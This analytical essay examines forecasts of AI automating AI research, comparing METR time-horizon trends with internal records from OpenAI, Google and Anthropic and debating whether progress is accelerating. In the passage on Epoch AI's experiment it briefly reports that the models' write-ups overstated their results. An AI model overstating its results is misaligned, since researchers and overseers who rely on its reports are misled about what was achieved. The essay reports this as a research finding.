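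At the other extreme, models can do some well-specified software projects far longer than the models' time horizons on METR's suite. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a huge game to run on a different system. Such projects would take a person weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect, but better than a horizon of about 12 hours would suggest. A forecaster who looked only at projects like these might conclude that AI had passed the one-month threshold early in 2026.

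### A delay or a slower pace?

The TH2 results suggest that models are worse at judgement-heavy research than at METR's tasks. If so, the effect on the forecast depends on whether their performance on this research follows the same trend with a delay or improves more slowly. METR could not determine which from its cross-domain study.

If the time horizon on research tasks only lags the horizon on METR's tasks, it is always shorter by a fixed factor k, and both double every D months. The research horizon then reaches any threshold D × log₂(k) months after METR's does. If k is 10 and D is 3.6, the delay is 3.6 × 3.3, or about 12 months.

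If the time horizon on research tasks also grows more slowly, every doubling on the way to the threshold takes longer, including the extra doublings needed to make up for the lower starting point. If the horizon is 40 hours on METR's tasks and a tenth of that on research tasks, the research horizon is four hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. At half the pace, or 7.2 months per doubling, closing that gap takes 39 months instead of 19.

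The table gives the date when the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours), counting from November 20, 2026. The lower starting levels are hypothetical, because nobody has measured a horizon for judgement-heavy research.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7.2 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | July 2027 | February 2028 | April 2030 |
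| 4 hours (10 times shorter) | July 2028 | February 2030 | November 2035 |
| 24 minutes (100 times shorter) | July 2029 | February 2032 | May 2041 |

If AI's capability on research tasks grows at the pace of METR's trend but lags behind it, even a hundredfold gap delays the forecast date by only two years. The same gap adds more than four and a half years if growth is half as fast, and almost 14 years at the pace METR found for self-driving. Misjudging the size of the gap therefore changes the date much more for forecasters who expect slower growth.

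Half the pace is a plausible assumption. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 7.2 months is also about threefold a year. The middle column would therefore describe research that relies on judgement if progress there had continued at the old pace while reinforcement learning sped up progress in coding and mathematics.

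Results on computer use and on tasks rated as messier suggest a delay, because models started from a lower level but improved about as fast as on METR's other tasks. But a program can check the results in both cases, so companies can train models on such tasks once they decide to. It is unclear whether this is also true of choosing research directions. Self-driving was the only field in METR's study that did not rely on a benchmark, and it had the slowest trend. A single field is weak evidence, especially one with its own safety requirements and hardware, but it shows that exponential growth at METR's pace is not guaranteed.

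The gap could also shrink. Companies have a strong reason to work on whatever their models do worst, and the better ratings for evaluation design suggest they are having some success. If they found a cheap and trustworthy way to score research judgement, the models' judgement might improve even faster than their coding does now.

This uncertainty affects some milestones more than others. The Automated Coder mostly needs the kind of skill that METR's tasks measure, while the Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research judgement. METR's cross-domain study notes that the date of full automation probably depends on progress in the last skills to be automated. If coding followed the top left cell of the table and research judgement followed the middle cell, AI could do month-long coding tasks in July 2027 but not month-long research tasks until February 2030.

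Forecasters could tell a delay from a slower pace by measuring the gap between the two horizons at two different times. A pure delay would leave their ratio unchanged, while the ratio would grow about 3.2-fold in a year if one horizon grew at half the pace of the other. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from records of OpenAI's own work that the gap is growing.

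## Do benchmark trends match the work done inside AI companies?

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at work given to them by the companies' researchers, though Google gives less detail. These records come from real projects instead of a test suite, so they can be used to check the time horizons in METR's chart.

In a post of September 6, 2026, OpenAI examined how members of its research organisation used coding agents, with an AI classifier judging whether each task had succeeded. The "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Dropping the uncertain cases probably removes some of the judgement-heavy work on which Kinniment and colleagues found models weakest.

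From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but agents still needed a lot of human guidance. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once.

OpenAI's November 18 post gives success rates without human intervention. The table shows the figures as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

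| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had changed its method since September, so these numbers don't continue the earlier series. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

The averages combine kinds of task with very different success rates. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). An average can therefore rise without any improvement in the models if the mix of tasks changes. For example, if researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring went from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47%. These shares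 are made up, but OpenAI's September post lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

Google's data support the same conclusion. One of the two main findings on AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. The 88% figure can't be converted into a time horizon, because correcting one line and redesigning the whole change both count as contributing.

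### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already argued for scepticism about recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In November he used the companies' figures to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that extend it, are badly misleading about real work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the horizons those models should have on METR's tasks, then compared these with the length of task that agents inside the companies complete 80% of the time.

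For the same models, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model as of September 1, whichever company had built it, he got a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. (The original "AI 2027" scenario does worse than the ECI conversion, with ratios of 111 and 114 where the conversion gives 33 and 41.)

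Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives the internal 80% horizons behind these ratios, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's own numbers lead to a similar horizon, even though its agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so two points are enough to draw it. If each band of task lengths is placed at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), success falls from 46% to 35% as task length doubles. Because this decline is gradual, the curve reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths. It gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

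ECI scores also support the benchmark side of the comparison, at least for the smaller ratios. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 16 points higher. At Epoch's rough rate of five points per doubling of the horizon, Astra's 50% horizon would be about nine times as long as GPT-5's, or 33 hours. Since 80% horizons have been between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons, Astra's should be between 5.5 and 8 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies 6.6 hours, which is within that range, if he used the same 12 minutes in both comparisons.

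The figure of 26.7 hours is harder to accept. By the same conversion, a model would need an ECI of about 176 to reach it, but Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record in November with 174. METR's TH2 results also suggest a lower figure, since a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or a work week, corresponds to 7 to 10 hours at 80%. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably about three or four times too large, though the ratios of 33 and 41 are unaffected.

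Naam's other claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The published figures allow a similar test over a slightly longer period. Fitting the same curve to the rates for March gives this comparison:

| Internal horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
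| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both lines have longer doubling times than the 3.6 months METR found on TH2, so the gap did widen. Over these seven months, METR's trend would have pulled ahead by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 3 at 80%. The factor of 3 is less reliable because it comes from extrapolating a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. A small change in either of the two success rates would change it a lot.

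### How much of the gap is real?

METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's hours. METR's task lengths come from skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI estimates the time "a human" would take, which for a task in the company's own code could easily mean a colleague who knows the code well. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that range applied at OpenAI, a horizon of 2.2 hours for an insider would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, and Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7. METR's result on TH2 is at the top of that 11-to-40-hour range.

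It isn't clear that the range applies. It comes from a few problems at one small organisation, and OpenAI did not time anyone. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that in a related study of how customers use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model estimated how long the work would take a human. A model's estimate for "an experienced human" could refer to either kind of person.

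Even if the difference in hours accounts for most of the gap, it supports the benchmark forecasts less than one might expect. To replace its researchers, a company needs AI that can match people who already know its code. A 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore correspond to only 9 to 33 hours of work for one of those researchers.

Some of the delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to improve results with an idea that doesn't work. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody removes impossible ones from the work delegated at OpenAI. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them.

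Suppose this was the true share in both March and October. October's success rates on the possible tasks would then be 58% and 44%, compared with 46% and 35% on all tasks. Refitting the curves to the possible tasks alone raises the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours. More surprisingly, most of the slow growth disappears, with the 80% horizon doubling about every six months instead of every 19. The correction is far too small to explain a factor of 33 by itself, but Naam's evidence for a rapidly widening gap seems to depend on there being few impossible tasks. The number of impossible tasks has not been published. It would help to know how often OpenAI's own staff succeed at the same tasks, since their failures would roughly indicate how many are impossible.

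Changes in delegation are harder to correct for. As agents improve, people hand them work they would once have kept, and OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting by human time removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be tidy or a mess. If half of October's two-to-four-hour tasks were of a messier kind that nobody had delegated in March, and agents succeeded on 30% of those and 62% of the rest, the average would still be 46%. Progress on the original kind of task would have been from 23% to 62%. (These are again invented figures.)

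But people also learn which tasks agents are good at. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. The growth in monitoring would have a similar effect. Changes in delegation could therefore make the measured improvement either too low or too high. The critics of Naam who cite these changes are right only if the first effect is larger, and the public data can't show that it is. OpenAI could settle this by giving a fixed sample of March's tasks to October's models.

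The ECI conversion matters less. It is rough, and *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether such a conversion is meaningful at all. Benchmark scores may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. But the conversion would have to be wrong by five doublings, or 25 points on the index, to account for all of a 33-fold gap. That is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. METR's direct measurements on TH2, which don't use the index, also give roughly the same horizon as the conversion.

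Finally, Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Naam used hardly any of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's scores had been rising slightly faster than OpenAI's before either speedup, and they are rising faster again now that both have sped up.

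But the lead seems too small to make the forecasts accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher than the first GPT-6 Astra, a difference of 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three. OpenAI would close that gap in about six months at the pace METR estimates.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI. It doesn't give a success rate for tasks of a particular length, so it provides no time horizon to compare with OpenAI's. Growth this fast can't continue for long, because at anything near the February-to-August rate, the share would reach 100% before the end of the year.

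### What the internal records imply for the date

If automating AI research requires a horizon of one working month, as the earlier calculations assumed, the trend on METR's tasks reaches that threshold in July 2027. The next table uses the same threshold but starts from the uncorrected internal horizons in mid-October 2026.

| Required success rate | Horizon in October 2026 | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it keeps its own pace since March |
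|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | July 2029 | 2041 |

At 50% success, the internal records delay the forecast by one to two years. That is a substantial correction, but the date still falls before 2030. The delay is much smaller than a ratio of 33 or 133 might suggest because each factor of two adds only one doubling time. Naam's argument mainly weakens the forecast in the bottom right-hand cell, where the horizon starts low and grows slowly. That cell is also the most sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would start at 44 minutes, double about every six months, and reach a month around the end of 2030.

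Unassisted success may also be too strict a test for now. An intervention could be a researcher rescuing the task, answering a question or changing their mind about the request. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October still involved an intervention, the total success rate on such tasks, with and without help, was above 70%. That total matters more for the speed of research, while the 35% unassisted rate matters more for a threshold that requires AI to work without people.

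The Automated Coder is defined by whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, and OpenAI's November post reports survey answers to a question close to this one. Among 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. An answer of 100% would be roughly the threshold for the Automated Coder. Asked about computing power instead, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's supply.

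The answers are hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice. The remaining 60% could also be much harder to do without than the first 40%, since somebody has to tell the agents what to do. Still, the question is easy to repeat, and if OpenAI asked it every few months, forecasters would have a trend in a measure much closer to the milestone than a benchmark score is.

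### Direct tests of research ability

Records of delegated work only cover tasks that a researcher has already chosen. A few experiments have tested AI on larger pieces of research.

The most favourable result comes from a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR asked all participants to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. It randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

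Because everyone did the same task, changes in delegation can't explain the difference. The design also avoids asking people to work without AI, which had driven developers away from METR's earlier trial. But the result only compares the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either makes people than they would be with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. Faster code is also easy to measure, so the task is closer to METR's benchmark than to choosing a research direction.

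Epoch AI set models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, asking them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company relying on them would have needed people to check them.

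Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method. It is hard to get a trend from experiments like this because once a discovery is public, it enters the training data of later models, and the next test needs a new discovery of similar difficulty. The experiments give one clean result per model and share no common scale, so forecasters can't calculate a doubling time to extrapolate.

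In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, but the split between engineering and research matches the other evidence. This split is consistent with an early date for the Automated Coder, which needs only the engineering, but it is evidence against using a coding trend to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

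Interviews at OpenAI suggest that the second milestone may not lag by much. The researchers complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

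## What could bend the trend, and has it already bent?

The dates calculated so far assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth can't stay exponential forever, because training would eventually need more computing power and data than anyone could supply. But it could speed up first if AI takes over enough of the research that improves the next models.

### Three curves that start out alike

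An exponential has a constant doubling time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling, as an epidemic does when few people are left to infect. (METR also uses a logistic curve to relate a model's success to the length of a task. Here the curve relates the time horizon to the date.)

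Suppose that the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, with r below 1. Then n doublings take

D × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 131 days (D = 131) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9), the total time approaches 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days but never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after about three years and seven months. Counting from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, that is September 2029.

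The table compares this curve with a steady exponential and with a logistic curve that starts at nearly the same pace and levels off at an invented ceiling of 200 hours.

| Time horizon | Every doubling takes 131 days | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Logistic, with a ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | September 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | June 2027 | April 2027 | May 2028 |
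| 2,000 hours (a working year) | September 2028 | January 2028 | never |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | February 2031 | November 2028 | never |

The best models of November 2026 had horizons of about 40 hours. All three curves reach that level within six weeks of one another, which is about a third of a doubling time. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three doublings, so a forecaster could not tell from these horizons which curve the models were on. Shrinking doubling times bring the date forward by only two months if the threshold is a one-month horizon, but for much longer horizons the shape of the curve affects the date more than anything else in the calculation.

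### The dispute over superexponential growth

One argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no human task would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects AI to match people within a finite time must expect the doubling time to shorten at some stage.

Another argument is that lengthening a project requires fewer new skills when the project is already long. Someone who can run a one-year project has little left to learn before running a two-year one, while going from a one-hour task to a one-day task may require planning, note-taking and recovery from mistakes. Cotra's point that agents could divide up long projects leads to the same conclusion. The doubling times on TH1.1 also give some support, since they are shorter for more recent periods. The doubling time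 on TH2 does not continue that pattern, although METR measured it on different tasks.

The 10% shrinkage comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for "AI 2027". The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) criticized the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, partly because the curve shoots up so soon that the starting horizon hardly matters. The effect is easy to reproduce. With this shrinkage and a first doubling of 4.5 months, a model with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months in 29 months. A model with a horizon of one second, 900 times shorter, reaches it in 39 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the second model would need an extra 44 months instead of ten.

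titotal also objected that the curve does not match the past. If doublings shrink by 10% each time, they must have been longer before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds. Run backwards, the curve takes 94 months to cover them, which would put a model like GPT-2 in spring 2017. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019.

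In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he kept superexponential growth as a serious possibility because of the argument about infinite horizons. That argument shows that doubling times must shorten if AI is to match people at tasks of every length. But the forecast also needs the date when the shortening begins and its rate, and the argument provides neither. With a first doubling of 131 days starting in February 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in November 2027 if each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, and in April 2033 if each is 5% shorter. titotal was right that the data give no reason to choose 10% over other rates.

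### Causes of a slowdown

The curves only describe a change of pace. To predict one, forecasters have to look at what drives progress.

Computing power is the most obvious limit. A company can triple its training compute every year while the bill is small compared with what it can borrow or earn, but not for long after that. Research done by AI agents faces the same limit, because agents need computing power to run. According to dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, OpenAI's data show that researchers at the 90th percentile of use were spending $7,500 a day on agents by mid-August 2026, about twice the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings.

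Reinforcement learning may have given capabilities a boost that companies can't repeat. Suppose a company's total training compute triples each year, and over two years it also raises the share spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% (both shares are invented). Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 9 × 50 = 450-fold over the two years, or about 21-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth falls back towards threefold a year. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expects the tenfold yearly growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027.

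Data could run short as well. People write new text far more slowly than companies scale up their models, and reinforcement learning needs fresh problems that a program can score. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a constant pace of progress already requires a growing research effort.

Companies could also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become before monitoring catches up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in the measure Pachocki had suggested. Extrapolating a trend doesn't account for such decisions, and the AI Futures Project explicitly assumes in its latest forecasts that there will be no substantial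 voluntary slowdown.

### Causes of a speed-up

The main reason to expect faster growth is the feedback loop between AI and AI research, which Davidson (2026) divides into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. More capable models supply more research labour. The added labour increases total research effort, though perhaps not by much if computing power still limits experiments. The greater effort then produces more capable models.

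Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strongly each gain in AI capability speeds up further gains. Suppose that one point of progress on a capability index makes researchers productive enough to add another half point, which adds a quarter point, and so on. The total approaches two points, so the feedback doubles the original progress and then has no further effect. If each point led to more than one further point, every round would be bigger than the last, and progress would accelerate until something else limited it.

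AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without causing runaway growth. It can also have a large effect on researchers before it has much effect on the models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must work if AI is to double the overall pace:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms. In Anthropic's example, where each normally triples in a year, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain. If training compute still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress in one. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate.
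2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally (a Cobb-Douglas function with weights of one half) and experiment compute grows no faster than before, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary uplift is greater still, perhaps 10.

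In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 12 in October 2026. Cotra finds the match with her own figure striking but calls that figure very uncertain. It depends heavily on the weights in the second step. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, a threefold gain in algorithms would require an uplift of 5.2 rather than 9.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

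The most direct evidence that the trend has already bent comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

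METR saw the unreleased models' scores and the date each became available to most employees, but it did not test the models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that those dates put models Anthropic never sold on the same timeline as its public ones.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit.

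Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. One such choice is the assumed distribution of difficulty across benchmark tasks. Recent progress looks faster if that assumption stretches the top of the difficulty scale.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The true speed-up is smaller than 1.9 if the first explanation is right, but still about 1.9 if the second is.

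Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate, which is a plausible reason. But the redactions leave outsiders with the AECI scores, which alone are compatible with anything from almost no change in pace to nearly a tripling.

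#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

In the interviews, one researcher explained how AI could have this effect, saying that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in the published version. Two of them mentioned hiring, and a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it was not AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

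Compute for experiments is harder to rule out than compute for training, because a company can give its researchers more of it without training larger models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Davidson considers the study strong evidence that more capable models supply more research labour, and moderate evidence that the feedback loop will keep accelerating. It counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

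#### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". By the time it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

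Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. However, crossing it requires twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR noted that Anthropic's progress had been rather slow for a while before late 2025. If the company's models improved faster in some earlier period, 1.9 times the recent average could be well short of twice the best rate.

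### How many models does it take to see a break?

Developers release only a few important models a year, so every estimate of a recent change in pace rests on a handful of points. A simple case shows how little they can establish. The error in a fitted slope is roughly

σ / √(Σ(x − x̄)²)

where σ is the typical error in one score, x is each model's date in years and x̄ is the average date. Suppose that six models are spread evenly over a year and that each score is typically off by three points. The formula gives an error of 3.6 points a year, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far, or 7 points, on either side.

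On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. In the simple case, the recent pace would be between 22 and 36 points a year, or 1.5 to 2.4 times the earlier pace. If the same six models had come out within six months, the interval would be twice as wide, from 15 to 43, and would include the possibility that the pace hadn't changed.

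A single jump can also look like a change of slope. If progress continued at 15 points a year but one advance lifted the last three of the six models by six points, the fitted slope would be about 23 points a year. That is about 1.5 times the true pace, although only the level had changed. Analysts also usually choose the date of a break after looking at the data, which makes it easier to find one in pure noise.

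Such a jump is a real possibility at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after, could explain the data from public models alone. He thinks the internal models rule this out, because adding them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. After a single jump, the later points should have lowered it again.

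dprkay refitted METR's points in several ways and came to a compromise. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well, and so does a slope of 1.69 times that begins ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but also lists plain noise as a possible explanation. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same underlying model, in which case the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to.

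Waiting for more scores would help more than further analysis to show whether progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, or rose lastingly to 29 points a year. The scores expected under these two scenarios diverge by 14 points a year, so after six months they would differ by seven points, more than twice the typical error in the example.

### A late arrival of an older speed-up?

nostalgebraist, who pointed out that OpenAI's ECI scores sped up about a year before Anthropic's, accepts that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled but doubts that AI assistance is the reason. OpenAI's speed-up came when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. If the cause was the same at both companies, large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic later.

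This would explain why the ratio for all developers is lower than Anthropic's own. OpenAI's speed-up had already made the industry's trend steeper before October 2025, so the change after that was smaller. It would also mean that the industry's best scores have begun rising faster only once since 2024, as different companies took the lead. The explanation fits the last few months less well, because a one-off gain should fade and METR judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. However, Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement.

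Google DeepMind's records give the sceptics some support. In an October article on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, the news site Decrypt wrote that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

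Google's researchers also use AI for most of their code, so if AI-written code were enough to double the pace of progress, the doubling should probably have appeared in Google's index. But Google's agents may be less useful for research than Anthropic's, and outsiders can't inspect either Google's index or Anthropic's redacted evidence. The two findings are compatible if the speed-up depends on how good a company's internal models are and how its researchers use them. In that case, Anthropic's ratio may not apply to the whole industry.

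### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a much sharper break in a different measure, loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

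In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 (0.12) than in the three years before (0.07). Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction normally takes a larger multiple of computing power.

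The ratio is large in large part because the earlier period was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the problem would have let the company apply a backlog of ordinary human ideas and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw does not insist that this is true but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

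If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the latest slope. Loss fell by 0.19 in three and three-quarter years, or about 0.05 a year, which is a third of the recent rate. On that view, the decline should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI is doing the work, the fast decline should continue. Measurement could also explain part of the shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and there is little test data. Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

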